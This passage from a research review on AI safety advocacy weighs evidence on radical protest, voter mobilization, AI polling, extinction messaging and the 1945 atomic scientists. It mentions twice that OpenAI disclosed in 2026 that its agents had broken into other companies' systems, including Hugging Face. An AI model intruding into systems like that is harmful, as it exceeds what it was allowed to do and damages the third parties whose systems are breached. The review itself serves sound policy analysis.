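The most consistent finding is that radical tactics make a group unpopular, though the group might accept this if its cause benefits. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Participants supported a movement less when it blocked highways or vandalized property. The dilemma is that tactics which attract attention and put pressure on institutions also tend to reduce popular support for a movement. In the German experiment, support for the protesters' actions was 8.0 on an 11-point scale when they stayed in the park, 5.9 when they blocked the street, and 5.6 when drivers also attacked them.

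Violence seems to reduce support for activists more reliably than nonviolent disruption does. Joly and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that reports of bombings and smashed windows consistently made people less supportive, whereas results for blockades and occupations conflicted. The effect of one group's violence on others in the movement is less clear. In a 2015 study, Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared 106 mostly nonviolent mass campaigns and found no general effect from an armed group fighting for the same cause at the same time. In individual cases, the armed group sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

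Evidence on support for the movement's cause is more divided. In five of the six experiments in *The activist's dilemma*, people who disliked the extreme protests also became less supportive of the movement's central cause. Most of the climate experiments find no such loss. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. Participants thought less of activists who blockaded and spray-painted a building than of those who held a peaceful rally. But in the British experiment, the extreme protest made people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it. According to the University of Copenhagen (2025), Clara Vandeweerdt found that news articles about a Danish motorway blockade and a disrupted snooker match in Britain did not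 change readers' concern about the climate. A larger British study drew 100 real articles at random from two years of coverage, and in its preliminary results the effects on opinion were mixed but mainly positive (Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*).

People can care about a problem and still reject a particular policy, so support for policy has to be measured separately. Simpson and colleagues found no loss of support for climate policies, and Joly and colleagues found none for the protesters' demands. In the French experiment, however, extreme protests reduced support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and more extreme protests reduced it further. That result deserves more weight than the German one because its larger sample (8,001 people, compared with 1,698) could detect smaller losses, and because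 the German participants were volunteers who were more left-wing and more often male than the population.

### What may be different for AI

None of these studies concerns AI, and the AI safety movement differs from the climate movement in ways that could change the results. Its moderate groups are much less well known. About half of the British public already supported Friends of the Earth before the M25 blockade, whereas most people have probably never heard of CeSIA or METR. Participants in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues read about a moderate group right after reading about the radicals, but someone who sees a news report about Stop AI blocking an office door may not hear of a moderate group for months, if ever. Without that comparison, some may assume that everyone worried about AI behaves the same way.

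Publicity for a radical group doesn't guarantee that people learn what it wants. In a British survey of 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but Berglund and colleagues found that only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately.

The experiments that found harm may also be more relevant to AI, because many people are only now encountering AI protesters for the first time. Mayrhofer and colleagues note that studies finding harm have mostly used fictional groups, while those finding no harm or some benefit have more often looked at real ones. They suggest that people react badly to disruptive activists at first and then get used to them. Opinions about AI policy may also be less settled than opinions about climate change, in which case a disliked protest could shift them more.

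Officials and executives differ from the public in that many already know the moderate groups and can tell them apart from the protesters, which could make a favorable contrast more likely. But they also know that many of the people involved came from the same movement, and an opponent could use those connections to discredit the moderates. If someone attacked an AI executive, moderate groups would have good reason to condemn the attack quickly, both because it would be wrong and because the Austrian experiment suggests that their support could depend on condemning it.

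PauseAI makes a sweeping demand but protests legally, so it doesn't fit the usual description of a radical flank. If the results of Simpson and colleagues carry over to AI, PauseAI should have little effect on support for moderate groups, while Stop AI's more confrontational tactics would be more likely to affect that support.

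## Statistical studies of whether protest changes policy

Researchers who study whether protest changes votes and laws have to rely on real protests, which aren't assigned at random. Suppose 20 US states have large protests about AI and 15 of them pass AI laws the following year, compared with 5 of the other 30. The protests may have caused some of those laws. But people in the 20 states may already have been more worried about AI, and that worry could have led to both the protests and the laws. A bill can also prompt a protest, since organizers often time marches for bills that are already moving. Adjusting for opinion polls fully corrects for the differences between the two groups of states only if the polls capture all of them.

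A better comparison needs something that changes the size of a protest but is unrelated to local politics, so several researchers have used the weather.

### Rain and the Tea Party

The Tea Party was a conservative movement that opposed taxes and the Obama administration. On April 15, 2009, the deadline for US tax returns, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its rallies across the country. *Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used that day's rain to estimate the rallies' effects.

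They sorted 2,758 counties into 588 where at least 0.1 inch of rain fell that day and 2,170 where it didn't. Wet places may differ politically from dry ones, so they compared counties with a similar historical chance of rain in April, and adjusted for past election results, income, race and other differences. Among such counties, whether it rained that day was close to a matter of luck. They confirmed that rain cut attendance roughly in half, then compared what happened later in the rainy and dry places.

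| Outcome | Average | Difference where it stayed dry |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population at the 2009 rallies | 0.16% | +0.08 points |
| Share of population at the 2010 rallies | 0.07% | +0.07 points |
| Strong support for the Tea Party, October 2010 | 12.0% | +5.7 points |
| Republican votes for the House in 2010, as a share of population | 15.0% | +1.0 points |
| Democratic votes for the House in 2010, as a share of population | 12.8% | +0.1 points (could be chance) |
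| Representative's conservative voting score in 2010, out of 100 | 41.5 | +4.3 |
| Chance that a Democratic representative retired | 4.7% | +9.4 points |

Republicans gained votes and Democrats didn't clearly lose any, so the rallies seem to have worked mainly by getting more people to vote. Dividing the effect on Republican votes by the effect on attendance gives about 12.6 extra votes for each extra protester, more than the protesters could have cast themselves. Madestam and colleagues think that people who met at the rallies formed local groups, which then recruited and persuaded their neighbors.

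The American Conservative Union based its 2010 voting score on 24 votes, so a difference of 4.3 points is about one extra conservative vote. That is a real change in behavior, but many of the bills would have had the same outcome without it. The retirement result is less certain than it looks, because only about a dozen Democrats retired.

### Can rain be trusted?

The figure of 12.6 votes per protester is valid only if rain affected later politics solely by changing how many people attended the rallies. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that rain could also have made the rallies less inspiring for those who attended, or less attractive to newspapers. In that case the rallies still mattered, but the figure would be wrong.

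*Rain, rain, go away* (Mellon 2025) raises a broader objection. It reviews 289 studies and lists 194 ways weather might affect an outcome other than through the cause being studied. According to a summary by PoliSciData, these effects could plausibly be large enough to overturn many published results. The objection is weaker against the Tea Party study than against studies of annual rainfall, because it is hard to see how rain on one Wednesday in April could change an election 18 months later except through the rallies.

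A more serious problem is that neighboring counties get the same rain. If a single storm covers much of the Northeast, hundreds of rainy counties there may amount to one piece of evidence. The statistician Andrew Gelman thought the study had closer to 5 or 10 independent observations than 2,758 (Gelman (2017), in *Protests affect policy*). In simulations, *Spurious Weather Effects* found that when both rain and politics vary by region, standard tests can show a nonexistent effect in up to 99% of cases.

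Madestam and colleagues tested for this by repeating their analysis with rain from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, when no rallies were held. If regional patterns were producing the results, rain on many of those days should have appeared to affect the 2010 election just as strongly. It did on 9.1% of the days for the Republican share of the vote, counting effects in either direction, and on 2.9% for all the outcomes combined. Regional patterns therefore probably don't explain the overall finding, but the evidence for any single outcome is weaker than it appears in the study's main tables.

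### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) examines Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties close to nonviolent protests. Violent protests had the opposite effect. Riots broke out in many cities after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. in April 1968, and Wasow used rainfall that month, as the Tea Party study did, to estimate their effect on voting. The riots probably moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans. In Wasow's simulation of the 1968 election, this shift was enough to make Richard Nixon president.

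Wasow's explanation is that activists' tactics influence whether newspapers write about rights or about disorder. When police attacked peaceful marchers, the marchers got more coverage, and it stayed focused on their cause. Civil rights leaders chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the police there to lose their tempers on camera. When protesters were violent, the coverage was about riots, even if the police were violent too. Opinion polls fit this account. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, while concern about crime and unrest peaked at about 41% in August 1967.

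The study's evidence is stronger for violent protests than for nonviolent ones, because rain helps to identify the effect of the violent protests. The estimate for nonviolent protests comes from comparing similar counties and following them over time, and these protests may have happened where voters were already moving toward the Democrats. Wasow also had no county-level record of 1960s news, so he couldn't check whether the places with the most coverage changed the most.

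### A riot that increased support for schools

Violence doesn't always produce a backlash among voters. In 1992, riots broke out in Los Angeles after a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist. Enos, Kaufman and Sands compared local votes on school funding measures in 1990 and 1992 and found a "marked liberal shift", as UC Merced's *Sands in the American Political Science Review* (2019) describes it. Support rose most in the neighborhoods closest to the riots and did not rise in the rest of California. In The Monkey Cage's *Will the violent yellow vest protests backfire* (2018), the researchers attribute the shift to new voters. Record numbers of people in Los Angeles, especially Black residents, registered after the riots, mostly as Democrats.

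The comparison works only if the 1990 and 1992 measures were similar enough that voters would have treated them alike without the riot. Enos, Kaufman and Sands defend this assumption in their *Online Appendix* by comparing the measures and the other races on the ballot. The comparison also covers only one riot.

The result is compatible with Wasow's. Wasow measured how white voters across the country chose a president, and most of them knew the riots only from the news. The Los Angeles study measured how people who lived near a riot voted on school funding. A riot could mobilize people who share the rioters' grievances and alienate those who watch from a distance, in which case its net effect depends on who decides the policy. Enos cautioned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying findings from the 1960s to the present, because racial politics have changed and those riots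 were far more destructive than recent ones.

### Most protest waves change little

Researchers tend to study famous protests, which may be famous because they worked. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, avoided this bias by starting from a record of nearly every US protest between 2017 and 2022 and identifying all 14 large waves, on subjects such as gun control, immigration and the climate. They looked for changes after each wave began, both nationally and in counties with more protest than others. The waves produced a lot of online activity but had minimal effects on opinion, votes or legislation.

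The exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, which increased support for Democrats and legislative activity on race. Size alone can't explain this, because the 2017 Women's March drew more people (over 4 million) without such effects. Gethin and Pons suggest that more confrontational protest has more impact, but one case can't establish that, and the murder itself may have changed minds. The first version of their paper, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, also found that the effects on voting intentions didn't hold in every analysis. Online interest in a protest's subject usually returned to normal within two weeks.

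*Do protests work* (Dickens, 2025) reaches a more favorable conclusion. Dickens, who discloses a donation to PauseAI US, reviewed five studies that used weather to estimate the effects of protests, and was 90% confident that protests work in some contexts. Combining the Tea Party study with one of the Women's March suggested that if an extra 1% of the population protests, the side they favor gains about 12 percentage points of the vote. But the evidence is thin. When Dickens added a hypothetical unpublished study with no effect for each real one, the estimate fell to about 6 points and could have been due to chance. Dickens also rejected a study of Black Lives Matter because rain in the weeks before the protests appeared to predict the election result as well.

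The two reviews disagree less than they seem to. The Women's March study that Dickens used measured votes for female candidates, while Gethin and Pons looked at policy views and support for the parties. Some effects may also take longer to appear than Gethin and Pons could observe. Dickens describes a study of the first Earth Day, in 1970, in which Hungerman and Moorthy found that people from places where it rained that day were less supportive of environmental protection in surveys from 1977 to 1993. The difference was clearest among people who were under 20 in 1970.

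### What is left after counting public opinion

If legislators mostly follow public opinion, protest may add little. The sociologist Paul Burstein has argued that elected officials who want to keep their seats will do what a clear majority wants, whatever activists do. In 2002, Burstein and April Linton reviewed studies from leading journals and found that parties, interest groups and movement organizations had a clear effect on policy no more than half the time. Few of those studies accounted for public opinion, so even this finding may overstate the organizations' effect.

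Giugni's *Useless Protest* studied the US environmental, antinuclear and peace movements between 1975 and 1995 and found that protest by itself had little or no effect on policy. Where protest did have an effect, it coincided with favorable public opinion and allies in government. Jon Agnone's work on environmental law suggests how protest and public opinion might work together, since it found that Congress responded more strongly to public opinion when there was more protest.

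Doug McAdam and Yang Su found a mixed pattern in congressional votes on the Vietnam War. After violent protests, Congress voted on the war less often but was more likely to vote for peace. After large peaceful demonstrations, it voted more often but was less likely to vote for peace.

Adjusting for public opinion can also hide a real effect. Suppose a march raises support for a law from 45% to 55%, and legislators pass it for that reason. A study that compares this place only with others where support is 55% will find that the march made no difference, even though it caused the law. The adjustment is right only if the protest didn't change opinion, and yearly polls often can't show whether it did. Giugni's result is good evidence that protest rarely moves legislators against public opinion, but weaker evidence that it can't move them by changing opinion.

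### The 3.5% rule

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared campaigns around the world that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. As Wasow reports, their 2008 study found that about 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They argued that nonviolent campaigns attract more people, keep their legitimacy and win over some of their opponents, such as soldiers who refuse to shoot. But the campaigns chose their own methods, and people may take up arms where peaceful protest is hopeless, which would make violence look less effective than it is.

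The "3.5% rule" comes from the same data. In 2013 Chenoweth pointed out that no campaign had failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. The rule only describes past campaigns, though activists have since treated it as a target. Few campaigns got that large, and most of those that succeeded were smaller. Chenoweth later identified two uprisings that failed despite exceeding 3.5%, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in the 2010s.

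The 3.5% rule has little to do with regulation. A ruler falls when the army, police and civil servants stop obeying, and huge crowds can bring that about. A legislature can ignore a crowd of the same size, and a technical rule may pass without any protest. In the United States, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people, three times the turnout for the 2017 Women's March.

Success has also become rarer. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and about 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. By 2023, the success rate of nonviolent campaigns was the lowest in more than a century, according to later work by Chenoweth that Gethin and Pons cite. Chenoweth suggests that governments have learned to wait out or divide their opponents, and that movements now rely too much on demonstrations organized quickly online.

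### What movement scholars think

In 2023, Social Change Lab, a British nonprofit that studies protest, surveyed 120 academics who specialize in social movements. About seven in ten thought disruptive tactics were effective for a cause that most people know about and support, but only about three in ten thought so for a well-known cause with little support. These opinions are informed, but they rest largely on the studies above, and people who choose to study social movements may be inclined to think well of such movements.

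Scholars are more cautious about protest's effect on policy. An essay in the American Sociological Association's *Collective Behavior and Social Movements 2026 Winter* (2026) says that protest can change policy directly but more often has spillover effects. Social Change Lab's own review placed only "low" confidence in the claim that protest influences policy. Dickens agreed, arguing that none of the weather studies had tested it. He overlooked the Tea Party study's results on congressional votes, but such results are rare.

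### What carries over to AI

The best evidence concerns US protests that drew hundreds of thousands of people or more before elections in which one party clearly stood for what the protesters wanted. AI protests have drawn thousands at most, and neither major US party is closely identified with the issue. If the Tea Party estimate applied anyway, a march of 2,000 people would add about 25,000 votes. That could matter in a close local race, but organizers would first need a candidate whom those voters could recognize as on their side.

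Executives of AI companies don't face voters, so this kind of influence has to go through a legislature, which takes time. Representatives from places with larger Tea Party rallies voted more conservatively within the same year, but the rallies' effects on elections took 18 months, and the effects of Earth Day may have taken a decade or more. A company can train and release several models in 18 months. If attention fades within two weeks, as it did after most recent US protests, a march just before a vote on a bill is likely to do more than one held when no decision is pending.

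AI policy is also hard to influence through protest because it is technical. A representative can respond to a tax protest by voting for lower taxes, but one who wants to "make AI safer" still has to decide which tests to require and what should happen when a model fails them. Giugni's finding about allies in government is probably the most relevant, since one of the movements he studied opposed nuclear power, which is also complex, dangerous and controlled by a few organizations. Protest about AI is more likely to change policy if someone in government already wants to act and, as in Kingdon's account of policy windows, a workable bill is ready.

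Direct pressure on companies might be faster, but these statistical methods can hardly test whether it is. Madestam and colleagues could compare thousands of counties, whereas there are only a handful of frontier AI companies. Most have offices in the same few cities, and they watch one another closely, so a protest outside one company may affect them all and leave no unaffected company for comparison.

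## Surveys and message tests: mobilizing the public, persuading officials and the cost of alarm

If public pressure on AI companies has to go through legislatures, its strength depends partly on what voters want and how much they care. Polls in 2026 leave little doubt that most Americans want the government to regulate AI. It is less clear how many would base their vote on the issue, or would still want regulation after hearing the arguments against it.

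### Support and salience

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% called it too fast, 8% called it too slow, and about a quarter thought it was right. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in May, 71% said too fast. Neither question mentions a policy, so these figures don't show how many people want a law to slow AI down.

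Similar majorities favor more regulation. In October, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even among people who said they love AI, 57% wanted more. The pattern extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries that varied the features of proposed rules to see which ones people preferred. On average, participants chose safety over innovation and government over private authority.

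Far fewer people see AI as a top political priority than support strict rules for it, though the share who do is rising quickly. People who want strict rules can still vote entirely on other issues, such as food prices. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 7% included AI in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. The October figure was level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation, at 61%.

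Congressional staff had noticed the low salience. In *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey by Punchbowl News, 6% of senior staffers expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterm elections, while 93% named inflation. A legislator who agreed with them would see little political risk in ignoring AI. Salience rose later, after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, but data centers and fears about jobs were also in the news, and these polls can't show how much each contributed.

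### How the alternatives change the answer

A poll can find a majority for or against a ban on more powerful AI, depending on which alternatives it offers. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a research group that studies opinion on advanced AI, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

| Choice offered | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
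| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| No local data centers or data centers with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centers or data centers with AI safety rules | 38% | 47% |

Campaigners for a ban could truthfully cite the 63%, and their opponents the 21%. Most of the ban's supporters seem to want some kind of control and will take a milder version if one is offered.

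The same voters favored much tighter restrictions when asked only to agree or disagree with a statement. 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Only 21% had preferred a ban to standards, even though that ban was also temporary and would last only until research proved more powerful systems safe. The two proposals differ, since a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans, but not by enough to explain a gap of 61 points. People tend to agree with survey statements, especially on subjects they have thought little about. The forced choices are therefore a better guide to what voters would accept, although the sample came from online panels that people choose to join.

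### Whether support survives counter-arguments

Many people answer questions about AI policy without having heard a case against regulation. Their support may be an impression formed on the spot, and a one-sided poll can't show whether it would collapse once an opponent told them that the policy would eliminate jobs or help China.

The most careful test comes from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side, reviewed by experts from both sides. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 59 to 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. But 77 to 84% found the arguments in favor convincing, and in the end 79% supported requiring AI programs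 to pass a government test before use, compared with 81% in 2024.

This is good evidence that support can survive a fair debate. However, the proposal covered programs that make decisions in areas such as hiring and banking, not frontier models that might escape control. Real campaigns are also rarely balanced, and a well-funded opponent can repeat one argument for months.

Competition with China is the counter-argument that pollsters have tested most often. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2025) describes in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that a majority would accept stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In an earlier poll by America's New Majority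 Project, the share who favored developing AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points to 33% after a single prompt about China leading the world in AI. In the same poll, 74% didn't trust China's ruling party to keep an agreement limiting AI, so the China argument may weaken support for an international slowdown more than support for domestic safety rules.

### Persuading officials or mobilizing the public

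Those who favor elite persuasion think AI policy is too technical and too urgent for a popular movement. An official can learn in an hour why a model should be tested before a company starts using it internally, but this would be hard to explain on a placard. Popular movements can also be slow. Britain's abolitionists, whom the leader of PauseAI UK admires, formed their committee in 1787 and won the ban on the slave trade 20 years later.

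Another reason is that advocates may lose control of the message. According to Transformer, Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, argued in September 2025 that crude slogans would take over a popular AI safety movement and that the movement would "muddy the policy conversation" with misguided proposals. Leicht also thinks a popular strategy would associate reasonable organizations with protesters whom officials regard as cranks. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who works in AI, gave Transformer the example of data centers' water use, on which AI safety advocates and other critics of AI often disagree. If people come to a march because of water use, the organizers may find it hard to interest them in testing frontier models.

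Leicht's argument is strongest against a broad coalition with no agreed demand. It is weaker against a campaign that recruits people around one policy, as PauseAI US tries to do by welcoming anyone who supports its proposed solutions, whatever their reason for worrying about AI. The industry and the political parties can also campaign on AI whether or not safety advocates do, so leaving the public out doesn't keep the debate technical.

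Supporters of mass mobilization point out that companies can outspend safety groups on lobbyists and elections, and that an official who privately agrees with a safety group may need to show colleagues that voters want action. In a 2025 report, Social Change Lab criticized most AI safety advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy", and argued that movements could put the necessary pressure on companies and policymakers. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, told Transformer that many technical and policy specialists underestimate the public's ability to understand complex topics.

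*Where is the AI safety movement?*, a Waging Nonviolence essay by a member of Social Change Lab, lists five things a movement needs: shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and a political opening. It argues that people were still more infatuated with AI than afraid of it, and that no triggering event had happened. The security incidents of 2026 may have changed that. But people also have to believe they can affect the outcome, and a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, suggests that many don't. Nearly three-quarters of Americans wanted slow, heavily regulated development, yet half expected companies to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards.

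### Whose preferences predict policy

The best-known study of whether governments do what the public wants gives some support to the strategy of persuading elites. In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared answers to 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, with what the US government later did. Once they accounted for the preferences of affluent Americans and organized interest groups, the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy.

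Branham, Soroka and Wlezien replied in 2017 that middle-income and rich Americans wanted the same thing on about 90% of those questions. When majorities of the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and middle-income Americans 47%. So much agreement makes it hard to tell statistically whose opinion mattered. Average citizens may often get what they want, even if Gilens and Page are right that their opinions aren't the reason.

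For AI, much depends on whether richer people want something different from everyone else. Navigator Research found that people who were confident about their own finances or the economy were more hopeful than anxious about AI (44% to 29%), while economically anxious people were more anxious than hopeful (49% to 23%). This hints at a division by income, but hopeful people may still want regulation, as most people who love AI do.

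Gilens and Page's result is also a weak argument against building a movement. They measured the opinions of ordinary citizens, most of whom weren't organized. A movement with members, staff and a lobbying operation would count as an interest group in their analysis. They found that mass-membership groups had some influence, though less than business groups.

### What briefing campaigns have achieved

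At least 100 British parliamentarians signed ControlAI's statement, which shows that many legislators will put their names to a warning about superintelligence. But signing a statement is much easier than defying a party leader in a vote. The signers also make up less than a tenth of the two houses, and the government controls most of the time available for passing laws. The signatures may matter most as political cover, because a minister who wants to act can point to them. Whether signers later asked for a debate, amended a bill or changed a minister's position would be a better measure of success than the number of signatures. CeSIA tries to influence policy wording directly through quieter briefings, but these leave little public evidence of who influenced the wording.

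### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Both campaigners and insiders have to decide how much to say about extinction. Critics think warnings about extinction distract from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake videos. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called such narratives "fearmongering" and urged people to discuss actual risks instead.

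*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

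The researchers found no consistent sign that existential headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, a borderline significant result after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, people who had read them rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

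These results rebut the critics on individual worry, at least over a few minutes. A person can worry about both bias and extinction. Institutions may be different, because a legislative committee that spends its only AI hearing on extinction can't spend that time on bias.

### Which warnings persuade people

Extinction warnings might be believable and still not move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have failed to produce sustained mobilization because people avoid thinking about death, struggle to imagine exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

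A real incident may make the larger danger easier to believe. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which American conservatives and liberals used a dial to record their reactions to a script as they listened. The first round's script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the break-ins that OpenAI had disclosed in July, whose victims included the AI company Hugging Face. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), listeners stopped treating talk of catastrophe as fearmongering, and many were horrified.

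The comparison is suggestive, but Engagious didn't assign people to the scripts at random and changed other parts of the script between rounds. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including mandatory incident reports and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. That finding may be more useful to insiders than the comparison.

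People who already know the subject may be hard to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. Among attendees with little prior knowledge, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. No self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered them. The attendees chose to come and there was no comparison group, so the size of the change is a poor guide to how the general public would respond. But if legislators are like the newcomers and their technical advisers are like the experts, a dramatic briefing could persuade a legislator and then lose its effect when the legislator consults an adviser.

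### False alarms and understatement

A warning that doesn't come true can make people ignore the next one. Some of the best evidence comes from tornado warnings. In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that US tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where false alarms had been more common. The likely reason is that residents had become slower to take shelter.

AI forecasts are harder to score than tornado warnings. Ten safe years wouldn't disprove a forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe in that period, but few listeners will remember that the forecaster also saw a 90% chance of no catastrophe. Precautions can look like failed forecasts too. OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model in February 2019 because people might misuse it, then released it that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have been sensible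 given what OpenAI knew, but it gave skeptics an example to cite whenever a company called a later model dangerous. Advocates can limit the damage to their credibility by giving probabilities and dates, and by saying in advance what would change their minds.

Understating a danger can do harm too. Suppose a safety researcher advises a minister on deepfakes for two years without mentioning a belief that AI could kill everyone. If the minister later reads about that belief in an interview, the researcher will seem evasive, and the earlier advice may look like part of a hidden agenda. Insiders who discuss only promising techniques can also add to officials' false sense of safety without saying anything untrue.

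Engagious found that people will support many safety policies without believing in catastrophe, which makes it tempting for advocates to understate their own worry about it. An advocate can reasonably begin with the harms an official already cares about, but concealing the larger worry risks losing the official's trust. The advocate can avoid this by stating that worry briefly and early, even if most of the meeting is about something else.

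### The suspicion of a corporate plot

AI companies have particular difficulty warning the public about AI because people suspect their motives. Gallup found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. The blogger Scott Alexander describes three versions of the suspicion in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). The first is that the warnings are advertising, since an AI capable of killing everyone would also seem capable of office work. The second is that companies want to distract people from present harms. The third is that they want regulatory capture, in which the government trusts a few well-connected companies with AI and bans everyone else.

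Alexander considers all three clearly false. Experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Some people have also risked their own money to give warnings. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Some executives held these views before they had anything to sell. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

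This is convincing evidence against the claim that companies invented the danger. Hoes and Gilardi's results also suggest that extinction warnings would be a poor way to stop the public worrying about present harms. But Alexander's evidence doesn't rule out regulatory capture, because an executive can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that small rivals would struggle to afford. A legislator can infer little from Amodei's views in 2013 about which regulations would suit Anthropic in 2026. To judge that, the legislator would have to look at what a company proposes, including whether the rules exempt small developers and whether they would ever stop the company from releasing its own models.

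## Historical comparisons: nuclear disarmament and climate campaigns

Historical comparisons can show that a strategy once worked in a particular way, but not how often it works, since famous campaigns may be famous because they succeeded. Participants also wrote much of the record, and people rarely describe their own efforts as ineffective. The cases are most useful for finding mechanisms, such as a government making an offer to quiet protesters and later finding it hard to withdraw.

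### The scientists of 1945

The physicists who built the first atomic bombs were insiders with rare expertise. Before the public knew the bomb existed, some of them tried to influence how the US government would use it. On June 11, 1945, a committee at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory finished a secret report for the government, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). It proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island before any use against Japan. It argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control, and that without such control an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". It estimated that other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years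 after Hiroshima.

A panel of senior project scientists disagreed with the report, concluding that no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. On June 21 the Interim Committee, which advised the government on nuclear policy, recommended using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings. Officials could therefore reject one group of experts' advice by following another's. Franck and his colleagues suspected that Americans might oppose using the bomb if they understood its effects, but secrecy laws prevented them from telling anyone, so they could not add outside pressure to their inside strategy.

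The physicist Joseph Rotblat had already left the project. He had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb, and asked to leave in late 1944, when it became clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb program. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, produced a dossier accusing him of spying. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. In Hirschman's terms, this was exit without voice, and it gave his colleagues no reason to reconsider their own work.

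Rotblat later asked why others had stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity, and those who gave it thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the first test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives, and some feared for their careers. The test took place on July 16 and the attack on Hiroshima on August 6, so anyone who waited for the test had three weeks to object.

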